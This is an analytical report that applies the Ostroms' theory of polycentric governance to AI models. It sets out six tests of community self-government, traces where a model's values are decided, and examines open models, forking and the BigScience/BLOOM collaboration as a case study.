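# Community-governed and publicly specified AI models as self-governing centers

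## What a self-governing center is, and where a model's values are decided

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Someone has to decide what it refuses, which side of a dispute it treats as right, and whose customs it treats as normal. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of these decisions for the models that most people use. Other groups have also built or shaped models, including volunteer researchers, nonprofit laboratories, national governments, and speakers of languages that the companies serve badly. In a few cases, members of the public have written principles that a company then used to train its model.

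Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, groups many such efforts together, distinct from AI that firms own and AI that regulators control, because the communities that produce and depend on the resources look after them. Whether that description fits depends on the project. A thousand volunteers, about as many as joined the BigScience collaboration, could build a model without governing it if someone else decided who can use it.

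The theory of polycentric governance explains what the canal diggers would still need. The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom and their colleagues developed it over five decades, mostly at Indiana University.

### Many centers, shared rules

The word "polycentricity" goes back to the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1951 that science succeeds because researchers adjust to one another's work without a director. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the idea to American metropolitan areas in 1961. They thought the overlapping cities, counties and special districts there might work as a system, while reformers saw only chaos and wanted to merge them. They wrote that "polycentric" connotes "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the text of her Nobel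 lecture, quotes the passage at length, including the caution that whether the centers act independently is an empirical question in each case.

Her research group tested the reformers' theory in the 1970s. It compared police departments that served similar neighborhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and elsewhere, and found no case in which a large centralized department outperformed the smaller ones. But some supporting services, such as crime laboratories, ran more efficiently with only a few producers.

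Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general rules under which the centers operate. He defined a polycentric political system more fully as one in which many officials and decision structures hold "limited and relatively autonomous prerogatives to determine, enforce and alter legal relationships", and none has a final monopoly on legitimate force. Making a rule, enforcing it and changing it are separate powers, and a group can hold one without the others.

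*Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) gives the most compact definition of a polycentric system, as many decision centers that each have limited and autonomous powers under one overarching set of rules. Without shared rules, these centers can fall into violent disorder. McGinnis (2016) points out in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* that there is no official definition. Different writers stress different features, but most include autonomy, limits and common rules.

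### Ostrom's design principles

These definitions mostly concern relations among centers. Elinor Ostrom studied what happens inside a center in her work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and each person's use leaves less for others. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users would ruin such a resource unless someone from outside imposed a solution. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found many groups that had avoided ruin by making their own rules.

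The rules themselves had little in common. The team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who may enter and 112 about who may do what, and no particular rule marked out the successes. So Ostrom moved up a level of generality. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight features that long-lived regimes tended to share and failed ones to lack:

1. Boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
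2. Proportion: rules fit local conditions, and people's contributions match what they take.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: the users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and one another.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first offense draws a light penalty and repeated ones a heavier penalty.
6. Conflict resolution: a quick, cheap, local way to settle disputes exists.
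7. Recognition: governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nesting: in large systems, small units sit inside bigger ones that handle what crosses their borders.

In her chapter for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, Ostrom warns against planners building one-size-fits-all projects from these principles, and she rewrites them as questions for local users and officials to ask. In her Nobel lecture, she says "best practices" might have been a better name. The evidence for the principles is solid but not overwhelming. Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed over 100 studies that had assessed them, and two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust regimes have most of the principles and failed regimes do not.

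Copying a model, unlike catching fish, leaves no less for anyone else. Garrido-Merchán answers this objection with an argument Elinor Ostrom made with Charlotte Hess, that knowledge does not run out but the labor of curating, documenting and hosting it does. That is correct, but it only addresses upkeep. Disputes over a model's values have little to do with depletion. They can arise when two groups want the same model to give opposite answers to the same question, since it can have only one default. So the parts of Ostrom's principles that guard against overuse apply only weakly to AI, while the parts about who makes the rules and who can enforce them apply well.

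### A center need not be a democracy

A center in a polycentric order needs autonomy but not internal democracy. McGinnis describes the basic unit of such an order as one in which some individuals make collective decisions that affect a group, whether or not they belong to it. Vincent Ostrom allows business firms as units of analysis, alongside political parties, public agencies and nation-states. OpenAI, a ministry, or a foundation with three trustees can therefore be a center.

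Elinor Ostrom's *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* lists "local tyrannies" among the hazards of decentralization, meaning that a leader or an elite may dominate even a small, self-organized local group and change its rules only when the change suits them. The problem is worse when the group is hard to leave.

Thiel (2017) explains in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges* that the 1961 article also set standards for what happens inside the units. The appropriate interests should be represented, and constituents should control the public enterprises that serve them. But these standards concern how well a center performs, so a city that ignores its residents is still a center, though a bad one.

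A self-governing center is a group that makes, changes and enforces its own rules over something it controls, which for AI is how a model behaves. The group needs autonomy, but its members must also make the rules themselves. Garrido-Merchán identifies this principle, collective choice, as what most sharply separates a commons from a firm, where owners set the rules, and from a regulator, where the rules come from statute.

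A center and self-government can each exist without the other. A new company with its own model adds a center without adding self-government. An assembly of citizens may deliberate very well, but if a company is free to ignore its conclusions, the assembly governs only its own discussion.

### Six tests of self-government

This report draws six tests from these texts for judging AI projects. Neither Ostrom compiled the list. Elinor Ostrom used the design principles to explain why some regimes last, while this report uses them to determine who is in charge.

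*Membership*, the first design principle, concerns whether anyone can say who belongs and whether the group itself decides. People cooperate more readily when they know who they are cooperating with, and Ostrom, in the chapter for Ingram and Hong, calls a group's power to determine its own membership an important first step. Boundaries that outsiders draw may mean little to local people. In one farming community beside Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, almost 80 percent of surveyed farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. AI adds a difficulty that fishing villages mostly avoid. Fishers who make the rules also live under them, whereas a model may have a thousand builders and a million users, so a project with a clear list of members can leave out nearly everyone its model affects.

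The test of *collective choice* is the third principle, which requires that most of those people can take part in making and changing the rules. Consulting them is not enough. Ostrom reports a comparison of two forests in Nepal. In Dhulikhel, a government office administered the forest, and the users had no way to express their views about its rules. In Jyalachitti, a user group took over in 1992 and wrote its own rules. The forest there grew back considerably, while conditions in Dhulikhel worsened. Two forests are weak evidence, and these two also differed in their sanctions and their ways of settling disputes.

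The requirement of *control over the model* comes from Aligica and Tarko, who hold that diverse opinions make an order polycentric only if at least one center puts them into practice, so a proposal alone does not count. A center can have control without full ownership. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom divided property into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. Schlager found that fishers who held only the first three could organize themselves, and that the right to exclude gave them further capability. The right to sell mattered less than economists had claimed. For a model, the right to manage corresponds to the power to change how it behaves, and the right to exclude corresponds to the power to decide who else may change it.

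A group also needs *independence of means*. Its means are money, computers, and usually a base model, which is a model that has finished its first and most expensive stage of training. Whoever supplies these can attach conditions. The test rests on another of Aligica and Tarko's requirements, that centers make their operational decisions autonomously from any higher level, and on the 1961 caution that formal independence may hide a lack of real independence. A group can buy from a large supplier and still pass, as long as it could go elsewhere. Elinor Ostrom observed that small incorporated communities could contract with bigger producers for public services and change the contract if the service disappointed them, while neighborhoods inside a large city had no such say.

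Rules need enforcement, which the fourth, fifth and sixth principles cover. Vincent Ostrom likewise argues that constitutions must bind the people who govern if they are to be more than, in James Madison's phrase, "a mere demarkation on parchment". Enforcement can be gentle. In the hills of Nepal, Elinor Ostrom once came upon a cow penned in the middle of a village. Its owner had ignored a verbal warning about the irrigation rules, so the other farmers had impounded the animal. The village council distributed the milk, the neighbors all knew whose cow it was, and the owner could get it back for a modest fee. It is not obvious what the equivalent sanction would be for a model whose copies run on strangers' machines.

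The last test, from the seventh principle, is *recognition by outsiders*. Groups without recognition can survive for a long time, but Ostrom notes that they must rely almost entirely on unanimity, since any member who loses a vote can call in the authorities against the rest. McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, adds that members are unlikely to keep making sacrifices for their rules if officials can impose new ones arbitrarily. Both have governments in mind, but Ostrom also cites a rewording by Morrow and Hull that covers any authority able to undermine the institution. This version suits AI better because a cloud company or a model hub (a website that stores and distributes models) can undo a community's decision as thoroughly as a government can.

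Two of the eight principles have no test of their own. Proportion between costs and benefits has more to do with whether volunteers stay than with who decides, and nesting describes the system around a center. Ostrom doubted that any list of principles could be both necessary and sufficient for a robust institution, so the tests are not a strict checklist. They are most useful for finding where a project falls short. A large commercial lab, for example, controls its model, raises its own money, enforces its policies and has undisputed legal standing, but it fails the test of collective choice.

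### Where a model's values get decided

The control test is hard to apply without knowing how developers make a model, because no one sets its values in a single step. Developers first choose the training data, often trillions of words. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are numerical settings, until the model predicts that text well. The result, called the base model, can continue a passage in many voices but has no settled manner of its own.

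Post-training shapes how a model responds. People write sample answers or rank the model's attempts, or another model grades the attempts, and further training adjusts the parameters to make the preferred answers more likely. Most of a model's refusals and stated values come from this stage. Some developers guide it with a constitution, a written list of principles for training the model or judging its answers.

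The remaining decisions do not change the model's parameters. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a product's operator places before the user's question, usually hidden from the user. A license defines what people who obtain the model may do with it, and a behavioral-use license allows copying and changes but forbids listed uses. Hosting means running the model on computers so that the public can ask it questions. The host can filter its answers, replace it with another version, or switch it off.

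Suppose a user asks a model whether the Jain vow of *sallekhana*, or *santhara*, is suicide. Some Jains, usually old or terminally ill, take this vow and fast until death. Many Jains regard it as a holy way to die. In 2015 a high court in the Indian state of Rajasthan treated it as suicide, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling the same month.

| Point of decision | What it settles about the answer | Who could decide |
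|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Whether the model has learned from Jain commentary or mainly from foreign news reports | The developers; a Jain library that supplies or withholds its texts |
| Post-training | Whether the model explains the vow or replies with a suicide helpline | A company's staff and paid raters; raters whom a community picks |
| Constitution | Whether respect for religious practice outranks the prevention of self-harm | A company; a panel of the public; a religious council |
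| System prompt | Whether a particular app discusses the vow at all, and in what tone | The operator, such as a hospital, a school or a temple |
| License | Whether a hospice may use the model to counsel someone who is considering the vow | Whoever holds the rights in the model |
| Hosting | Whether the answer reaches the user, and which version of the model writes it | The owner of the computers, such as a cloud company or a university |

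A group can have some influence without controlling all six points, and in practice different parties often control them. But influence at one point lasts only if whoever controls the next doesn't undo it. A Jain council might write a good principle about the vow, and a company might decline to train on it. If the company does train on it, the operator of an app can still instruct the model to avoid religion. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, someone else can redo its post-training. Early choices also limit later ones, since an operator's instructions are a poor substitute for texts the model never learned from.

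Drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Garrido-Merchán argues that people govern an AI resource partly through licenses and norms and partly through technical arrangements, above all by granting or withholding access to a model's parameters. Applying the control test therefore means finding where a group's decision takes effect, then asking who could reverse it downstream without the group's consent.

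### The argument under examination

The case for having more centers rests largely on what happens when one of them makes a mistake. Elinor Ostrom puts it in numbers. Imagine a string of fisheries along a coast, and suppose that any change of the rules has a one-in-ten chance of failing. Under a single agency, one change in ten fails along the whole coast. With three independent authorities each still fails one time in ten, but all three fail together only once in a thousand, because 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000. (Her essay prints 1/100, which is the figure for two authorities.)

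This result depends heavily on the authorities being independent. Suppose that half of each authority's risk comes from something they share, such as a survey of fish stocks whose errors cause all of them to fail one time in twenty. Each authority still fails one time in ten, but all three now fail together about one time in twenty, some fifty times as often as if their failures were independent. Three communities that adapt the same company's base model similarly share the risk from any faults in that model.

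The comparison is imperfect because everyone can recognize a collapsed fishery, but people disagree about what a failure of values would look like. A second authority may still be worth having, since it lets people who reject one answer find a model that gives another. It helps them only if the model is good enough to use or if other developers take something from it. *Weight* here means how much a model matters to others through its capability, its use and its influence on other developers. Weight is separate from the six tests, so a village's perfectly self-governed model could have far less of it than a company's model with no self-government.

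The claim that community-governed and publicly specified models make the control of AI more polycentric therefore needs two things to be true of the same projects:

1. Some projects pass the six tests: their members make, change and enforce the rules for how a model behaves, with means that no outsider can simply withdraw.
2. Those same projects carry weight.
3. Therefore they add independent authorities over the values of AI models, beyond the companies that already hold that power.

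## Why an open model is not yet a community-governed one

Open models are an obvious place to look for projects that pass the six tests, but being able to download, study and change a model does not mean that the public governs it. Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people widely celebrate open source as a way to democratize the governance of AI as well as its development. The term "openness" also blurs the distinction, because its definitions in AI started from open-source software and, according to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), have since widened to include open science, open governance and democratization.

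People who work on open models disagree about whether openness leads to community governance. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports on a workshop where some participants saw openness as the main way collective governance would emerge. Others thought its value depended on who gets to build the systems and make the decisions, and the evidence favors their view.

### Three properties that come apart

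Openness means anyone may inspect and copy a model. Participation means people outside the core team contribute work or opinions. Community government means the members make the decisions. A project can have one of these with little or none of the others.

OLMo, a family of models from the nonprofit institute Ai2, is among the most open language models. Two OLMo models scored 89 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, tied with the Swiss model Apertus for the highest score. But Ai2 has authority over OLMo's development, as Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. Outsiders help mostly by studying what Ai2 has released. For example, two researchers traced erratic behavior in language models to fragments of text that rarely appeared in their training data, and Ai2 used the finding to improve its own models.

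The public can also help shape a model that is not open. In 2023 Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model on principles that about a thousand Americans had helped write, but it kept the parameters private and decided for itself what to do with the results.

Community-governed models that aren't open are harder to find. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, comes close. It built speech-recognition models for the Māori language and restricts access to them because it wants Māori to decide who benefits. The example doesn't fully separate governance from participation, since Māori speakers also donated the recordings, and members who make decisions are participating by definition.

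Published measures of openness do not capture these differences. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* awards up to 18 points for access to a model's parameters, data and methods and for the licenses on each. The European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University, has fourteen criteria, such as whether developers document their code and publish their data sources. Neither index has a criterion for who makes decisions about a model. In August 2026, the first five text models in the European index included one by the BigScience volunteers, one by Ai2 and one by a company, Hugging Face.

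### Selective before release, broad after it

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. To choose the projects, they began with the 250 most downloaded text models on Hugging Face that met a threshold for reuse. This sample contained no community-driven projects, so they added several they already knew. That absence is an early sign that such projects have little influence. The study relies on developers' own accounts, mostly from successful projects, so it may make the projects look more collaborative than they were.

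The researchers sorted the projects into five organizational models:

| Organizational model | Examples | Who makes the main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Llama (Meta), SmolLM (Hugging Face) | Company staff; users can make requests |
| One research institute | OLMo (Ai2), SEA-LION (AI Singapore) | The institute, with some influence from funders and partners |
| Several research organizations | OpenGPT-X (ten German organizations) | The partners, in roles that a grant agreement assigns |
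| Grassroots project with a nonprofit sponsor | Pythia (EleutherAI), Bielik (SpeakLeash), Aya (Cohere for AI) | A core group that works for the nonprofit or is close to it |
| Grassroots project with a company sponsor | BLOOM (BigScience) | Working groups of volunteers, with a strong and sometimes final say for the company |

The study's categories are not always clear-cut. Aya counts as nonprofit-sponsored in the findings but company-sponsored in the discussion, because its sponsor was the nonprofit arm of the company Cohere.

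The contributors as a body do not make the final decisions in any of the five. Even among the grassroots projects, SpeakLeash's founders make the critical decisions about training, EleutherAI's core team controls its main software, and Hugging Face's chief science officer had final authority in BigScience.

Developers are also selective about who collaborates with them before a model's release. Training a base model takes expensive computers and scarce expertise, some companies keep their methods secret, and teams have to agree on any partnership before the work begins. Post-training stays mostly in-house too, though Hugging Face showed an unfinished version of SmolLM to a few startups and used their comments. Collaboration becomes broad only after release, when anyone can test or adapt the model. The Indonesian company GoTo, for example, turned SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages,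 into a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese.

Outsiders therefore arrive in large numbers only after the developers have settled most of the model's refusals and stated values.

The reasons for keeping outsiders away may not apply to values. A lack of expertise is a good reason not to let 300 volunteers tune a training run, but a much weaker reason to stop them from deciding what the model refuses to do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that considers which training decisions a community could make, finds low-level architecture choices too technical to be suitable. It suggests that the choice of values could suit a community well, because that question is normative and calls for input from many kinds of people.

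The interviews reveal little about how developers handle such choices. Linåker and colleagues call it striking that responsible AI practices and safety were largely absent from their findings, though this may be partly because they asked mainly about collaboration.

### What members decide in community-run software

Software developers met the same confusion two decades earlier. In 1998 a group of them coined the term "open source" to appeal to business, and companies were soon founding open-source projects of their own. O’Mahony (2007), in *The governance of open source initiatives*, points out that an official body certified open-source licenses but nobody certified who ran a project. She drew on more than 80 informants from four large projects (Apache, Debian, GNOME and the Linux Standards Base) and identified five properties of community-managed software:

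- Independence: no single sponsor supplies the resources or controls the decisions. If employees of one firm win a majority on GNOME's board, someone has to step down.
- Pluralism: competing approaches can coexist, and no group becomes permanently dominant. Debian elects its leader every year.
- Representation: members have a say in decisions that affect the whole community, and leaders answer to them. Any Debian member can propose to recall the leader.
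- Decentralized decisions: authority does not all sit with one organization. The people who maintain a piece of code usually decide what goes into it.
- Autonomous participation: people can join and contribute on their own terms.

She describes a public development process as necessary but not sufficient for community governance. She and Joel West had studied 12 company-founded projects. Most did their work in public, but only 2 let the wider community decide when to release the software.

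O'Mahony thinks "self-governed" is the wrong term even for community-managed projects, because the mature ones have formal leaders, representative bodies and foundations. These projects can still pass the six tests, which allow representatives as long as members can change the rules. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, O'Mahony and Ferraro found that members of one project created formal authority and then limited it democratically.

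Decentralization is the hardest of the five properties to carry over to a language model. A volunteer can maintain one Debian package and make most of the decisions about it. But a model has no separate package for its answers about religion, and a change in training meant for one topic can affect others. Members of a community governing a model would therefore have to settle more questions together than programmers do, which makes representation more important.

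Projects can acquire these properties late. Debian's members had no formal representation until a transition that began in 1997 and led to annual elections, and Python replaced its single leader with an elected board after decades. Linux's founder is still in charge. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares the earliest and latest versions, up to 2022, of the written governance rules of 637 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 358 projects both versions dated from the same day, so the main comparisons use the other 279.

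The rules grew more detailed. The average document covered 3.46 categories of role at first and 3.95 later, and categories of action rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Less than half of each increase remained after the researchers corrected for later documents being longer. Oversight roles took up a larger share of the rules, while the share about the project's leader did not change measurably. Noori and colleagues conclude that projects mostly add to their first rules and seldom rewrite them. But a committee described in a document may never meet, so the study can't establish that decisions moved from founders to members.

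Gradual change of this kind suits software that lasts for decades, but model projects are much shorter. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that many open AI projects appear for a month or two, then vanish, and earlier research describes Hugging Face users as "nomadic", quick to leave one model for the next. A model's contributors can't count on having years to win control, so if they want to govern it, the initial rules probably need to give them that right.

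### Are open weights necessary?

Drawing on Ostrom's theory, Garrido-Merchán calls an AI institution commons-governed if a defined community sets its own rules for accessing, contributing to and benefiting from a shared resource. His taxonomy is a grid with five rows for the resources that go into AI (data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy) and eight columns for Ostrom's design principles. A project fills only some of the 40 cells. He identifies ten recurring types. A data cooperative, for example, does well on collective choice but usually lacks computing power, while a public computing program has it but lets officials decide who may use it.

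He argues that open weights are "necessary but insufficient" for a model to be a commons. A company that publishes a model's parameters but keeps the training data and computers to itself has shared one model but not the means to make another. He therefore expects a commons to last only if it covers several rows of the grid. The grid's ratings are his own judgment, and he calls them a map rather than a measurement. His rating of BLOOM as strong on collective choice looks generous, given Hugging Face's final authority.

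The cases so far support the claim that openness is insufficient for community governance, but it is doubtful that openness is necessary. Several of Garrido-Merchán's own ten types restrict access. In one, institutions such as hospitals jointly train a model without sharing their patient records, and only members benefit. In another, Indigenous peoples control data about themselves, and he accepts that a fully open collection can violate their authority. Likewise, a community must hold the parameters of its own model, but that does not mean everyone else must have them too.

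### The right to fork

To fork a project is to copy it and develop the copy separately. Open models permit this, and it gives rise to a serious objection to everything above. If people who dislike a model's values can leave with a complete copy, perhaps they don't need a vote. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can copy an open model and change how it behaves.
2. Anyone who can do that need not live with the developers' choices.
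3. People need a voice in a decision only if they would otherwise have to live with it.
4. Therefore nobody needs a voice in how the developers of an open model set its values.

The argument is strong. When two groups want opposite answers from a model, a fork lets each have its own, whereas a vote leaves the losing side with a model it dislikes. People also use this freedom often. An interviewee from Meta told Linåker and colleagues that others had uploaded about 60,000 modified versions of Llama. Developers also have a reason to listen to users who could leave for a fork.

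The first premise is true mainly of small changes. Adjusting a model's tone or refusals takes fairly little computing, but changing its training data means training it again. The final training of Teuken-7B, a small model from the OpenGPT-X project, took 800,000 hours of processor time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code, which many open releases leave out. Some licenses also exclude certain users. The developer at Ant Group could not apply for a Llama license because his identity documents placed him in mainland China.

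The second premise fails because a fork does not change the original model. Suppose the Jain council retrains a copy of an open model so that it explains the vow of *sallekhana* with respect. A hospital that runs the original may still answer a Jain patient's question with a suicide helpline, and the patient had no part in choosing the model. The council is unlikely to persuade the hospital to switch, since 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 percent of downloads. The copy also starts with values from the original developers' training, and further training may not remove them all. This matters less if the developers also publish the base model, because the council can then do all of the post-training itself, although the developers will still have chosen the pretraining data.

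Even if both of these premises held, the conclusion would not follow for groups. Ten thousand speakers of a language can't each maintain their own model. If they fork one together, they have to agree on how the shared copy behaves, and any member who loses that argument is again left with a model whose behavior others chose. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar distinction about data trusts, where a trustee manages data on behalf of the people who supplied it. How much collective choice those people have depends on whether they can instruct the trustee or can only leave. A fork can give a group control over a model, but the members still need a way to instruct whoever runs it.

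## Who made the decisions in BigScience

BigScience was a volunteer research collaboration that ran from January 2021 to May 2022 and produced a large language model, BLOOM. It tried from the start to give its members a say in their shared model. They decided a good deal, especially about its training text, but had far less say over who held final authority, which stayed with the company Hugging Face.

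### A company, two public bodies and a supercomputer

*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues 2022), the organizers' own account, traces the project to conversations among Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI is the French public body behind the supercomputer Jean Zay, which IDRIS operates. The machine had nearly 2,700 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training. The three soon decided to train a language model with around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training most models of that size in private, without any oversight from outside researchers or the people the models might harm.

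The application for computing time listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. The founders had therefore chosen the machine, the product and the guiding values before most members joined. The timing mattered because some researchers were then arguing that the push for ever larger models was itself dangerous. Members who agreed could help build this model more carefully, but most had joined too late to debate whether to build it.

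The text collection, ROOTS, came to 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, according to *BLOOM* (2024), the members' paper on the model. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The engineers trained it from scratch rather than starting from another developer's base model.

### The committees on paper

BigScience described itself as a one-year workshop. Its founders took inspiration from the physics experiments at CERN, where thousands of researchers share one machine. Wolf was the general chair, and the workshop also had two steering committees and an organization committee.

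The scientific steering committee was the project's broadest body, made up of everyone in the founding collaboration, about 260 people. It could advise on any scientific or organizational matter and suggest new directions, but it could not make binding decisions. Any member could also propose a new working group.

The public-infrastructure steering committee consisted of people with a stake in Jean Zay. By a two-thirds vote, it could veto decisions about how the project used the machine or what data passed through it. Its job was to keep the project within the machine's rules and ensure that the machine's other users benefited. Because the data included training text, the veto could also affect what a model learned to treat as normal. Akiki and colleagues don't mention the committee ever using it. The members had no equivalent veto over the organizers.

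The organization committee, a collection of working groups, did most of the work and made most of the decisions. It began with ten groups and eventually had 30, on subjects such as data sourcing, privacy, model design, evaluation and carbon footprint. Members could ask to join any group if they had some time and a relevant interest or skill. But in BigScience's *Working Groups*, the organizers restricted the project to researchers and people with professional expertise in its social aspects, and warned that it was a poor place to learn about AI.

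The same rulebook covers the chairs, who coordinated each group and organized how it made decisions. Volunteers nominated themselves and the existing chairs had a say in whether to accept them, whereas Debian's members elect their leader. If someone had to choose, the working group on workshop organization voted. That group listed 16 members, including Wolf, who could also ask people not to become chairs, or to step down, if they were not putting in enough work. The organizers apologized in advance for "a certain degree of arbitrariness" and said that the project's success mattered more than anyone's wish to be a chair.

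Groups were supposed to decide by consensus. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) distinguishes this from unanimity: participants had to discuss a decision until they had dealt with every major objection, but they did not all have to agree. Objections counted if they came from participants who were directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise.

Consensus has an advantage over voting in a group like this one. A handful of Yoruba speakers could never outvote hundreds of English-speaking computer scientists, but they could raise an objection that the others had to answer. However, someone has to judge which objections are major, and the rule provides no way to end an argument. Jernite and colleagues report that in a few cases, participants who were stuck asked a core organizer to decide.

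### A charter for the members

The members' most deliberate attempt to agree on values was an ethical charter. It began as a shared document in which people listed the values they thought they had in common. They then held interdisciplinary meetings every two weeks for several months and exchanged written comments in between. Akiki and colleagues report that the discussions grew emotional at times and that most collaborators were hard to involve until there was a first draft to react to.

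The drafters named five values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. They borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist even when they conflict, rather than try to make everyone define or rank the five in the same way. This suited an international group, but it left open which value should take priority when two clashed.

After participants had contributed to the charter, experts in applied ethics and law made the final revision. The project then adopted the charter through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues concede that the questionnaire left less room to discuss individual points, but it reached collaborators who had no time for long debates about ethics. They do not report how many people answered, so it is hard to know what share of the members approved the text.

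BigScience gave any member who disagreed with a value the right to object "at appropriate times and places", and promised to revise the charter when necessary. It named no penalty for breaking the charter and no body to hear complaints.

Unlike the kind of constitution that developers use to train a model, the charter guided the members' conduct and the documents they wrote, including the data rules and the license. Nobody graded BLOOM's answers against the five values. The members later trained a version called BLOOMZ to follow instructions, but they used tasks such as translation, summarization and question answering, with no list of principles. BigScience therefore decided very little about values in post-training and influenced the model's values mainly through its choice of training text.

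### From eight languages to a trained model

The choice of languages is the clearest example of members making a decision that reached the model. The job belonged to the working group on data sourcing and representativeness. As the *BLOOM* paper describes it, the process ran as follows:

1. The project started with eight of the world's largest languages and invited fluent speakers to join the work.
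2. On the advice of language communities, it widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages.
3. Any three participants who were fluent in another language could then add it, provided they committed to choosing the sources and guiding how the project processed them.
4. Members held events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, to find suitable texts. This produced 252 sources.
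5. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language, which removed spam and other text that no person had written for people to read.
6. The project added a large body of text from the web, and the engineers trained BLOOM on the result.

The third step is a strong form of collective choice. Three people could add a language to one of the world's largest models without winning a vote or persuading a company that it was worth the money. The rule also tied the right to decide to a duty to contribute, much as Ostrom's second principle recommends.

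ROOTS includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Japanese or Russian, although the project had contributors living in Germany, Japan and Russia. The charter had set an immediate goal of covering the 20 most spoken languages, which include all three. Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that the project could only cover languages whose speakers managed to commit enough time. This let volunteers decide, but it also made a language's inclusion in the model depend on who had time that year.

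Getting a language onto the list did not give it much influence either. English supplied about 485 gigabytes, or 30 percent of ROOTS, while the 21 Niger-Congo languages together supplied about 0.4 gigabytes, or roughly 0.03 percent. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, had 170 kilobytes, less text than a short novel. These proportions, which members did not choose, mostly reflect how much digital text exists in each language. As a result, speakers of Chitumbuka could win the decision to include their language and still have almost no effect on how BLOOM behaves.

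The web text in the sixth step fits less well with the members' stated values. The people working on data had criticized large web crawls for their biases and because so little is known about where the text comes from. They wanted speakers to choose the sources instead. Yet 38 percent of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a filtered collection of web pages. The *BLOOM* paper says this was because using web text was standard practice and because a model of that size, with that much computing time, needed more text than the members' own sources could supply. The founders' early decision to build a very large model therefore limited how far the members could later follow their values when choosing data.

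Members of several working groups disagreed over which kinds of personal information to remove from this web text. The available tools made mistakes, and a filter for identity numbers may also delete ordinary numbers and dates that a model needs to learn from. Jernite, Pai and colleagues write that the argument tested the consensus process before the groups settled on rules. The project applied the rules only to the web text, where it thought the risk to privacy was greatest, and accepted some wrong deletions. This is the best recorded case of the members resolving a conflict between values themselves, though the account does not record who gave way.

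In BigScience's *Data Governance*, the members also proposed a network of organizations to look after the training text once the workshop was over. Data providers, such as national libraries, would supply text, and data hosts would store it for at least a year and control access to it. Each host would ideally come from the same region as its providers, so that people who understood the local law and customs would handle requests to use or remove a text. The organizers were looking for partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam.

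This network would have given some power to people outside the project whose writing went into the model, but the members could not fully establish it before training began. They got explicit permission from some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate for as long as possible so they could treat each one differently. They judged that they could distribute 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS. Even a working network could not have done much for someone who objected after training, because deleting a text from ROOTS does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

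### How many people took part

Descriptions of BigScience usually mention a thousand researchers or more. The figures count several different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 260 | People in the founding collaboration, who formed the scientific steering committee |
| Over 1,200 | People who registered and received access to the project's communication channels |
| 365 | People whose direct contribution to a released product the organizers could trace |
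| 308 | Traced contributors whom the organizers could place on a map |
| 38 | Countries where those 308 people lived, whatever their country of origin |
| 24 | People who answered the survey at the end |

About three in ten registered participants made a traceable contribution. The true share of active members is probably higher, since the records may omit people who contributed in meetings. The largest group came from the United States. Some sources count more countries, including the charter (50) and the study by Linåker and colleagues (66), presumably because they include people who only signed up.

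The survey is too small to establish whether members felt in charge. Its 24 respondents were 2 percent of those who registered, and people who had enjoyed the project were probably more likely to reply. They rated it highly, and almost 70 percent said they would join a follow-up. Their complaints are more informative. They said that communication between working groups was poor, that English dominated, and that people who joined late struggled to find their way among so many channels. Most wanted "a bit more steering" next time, along with more funding and the chance to join earlier. Members who wanted more steering may have been happy for someone else to make decisions, or they may just have wanted to know who was making them.

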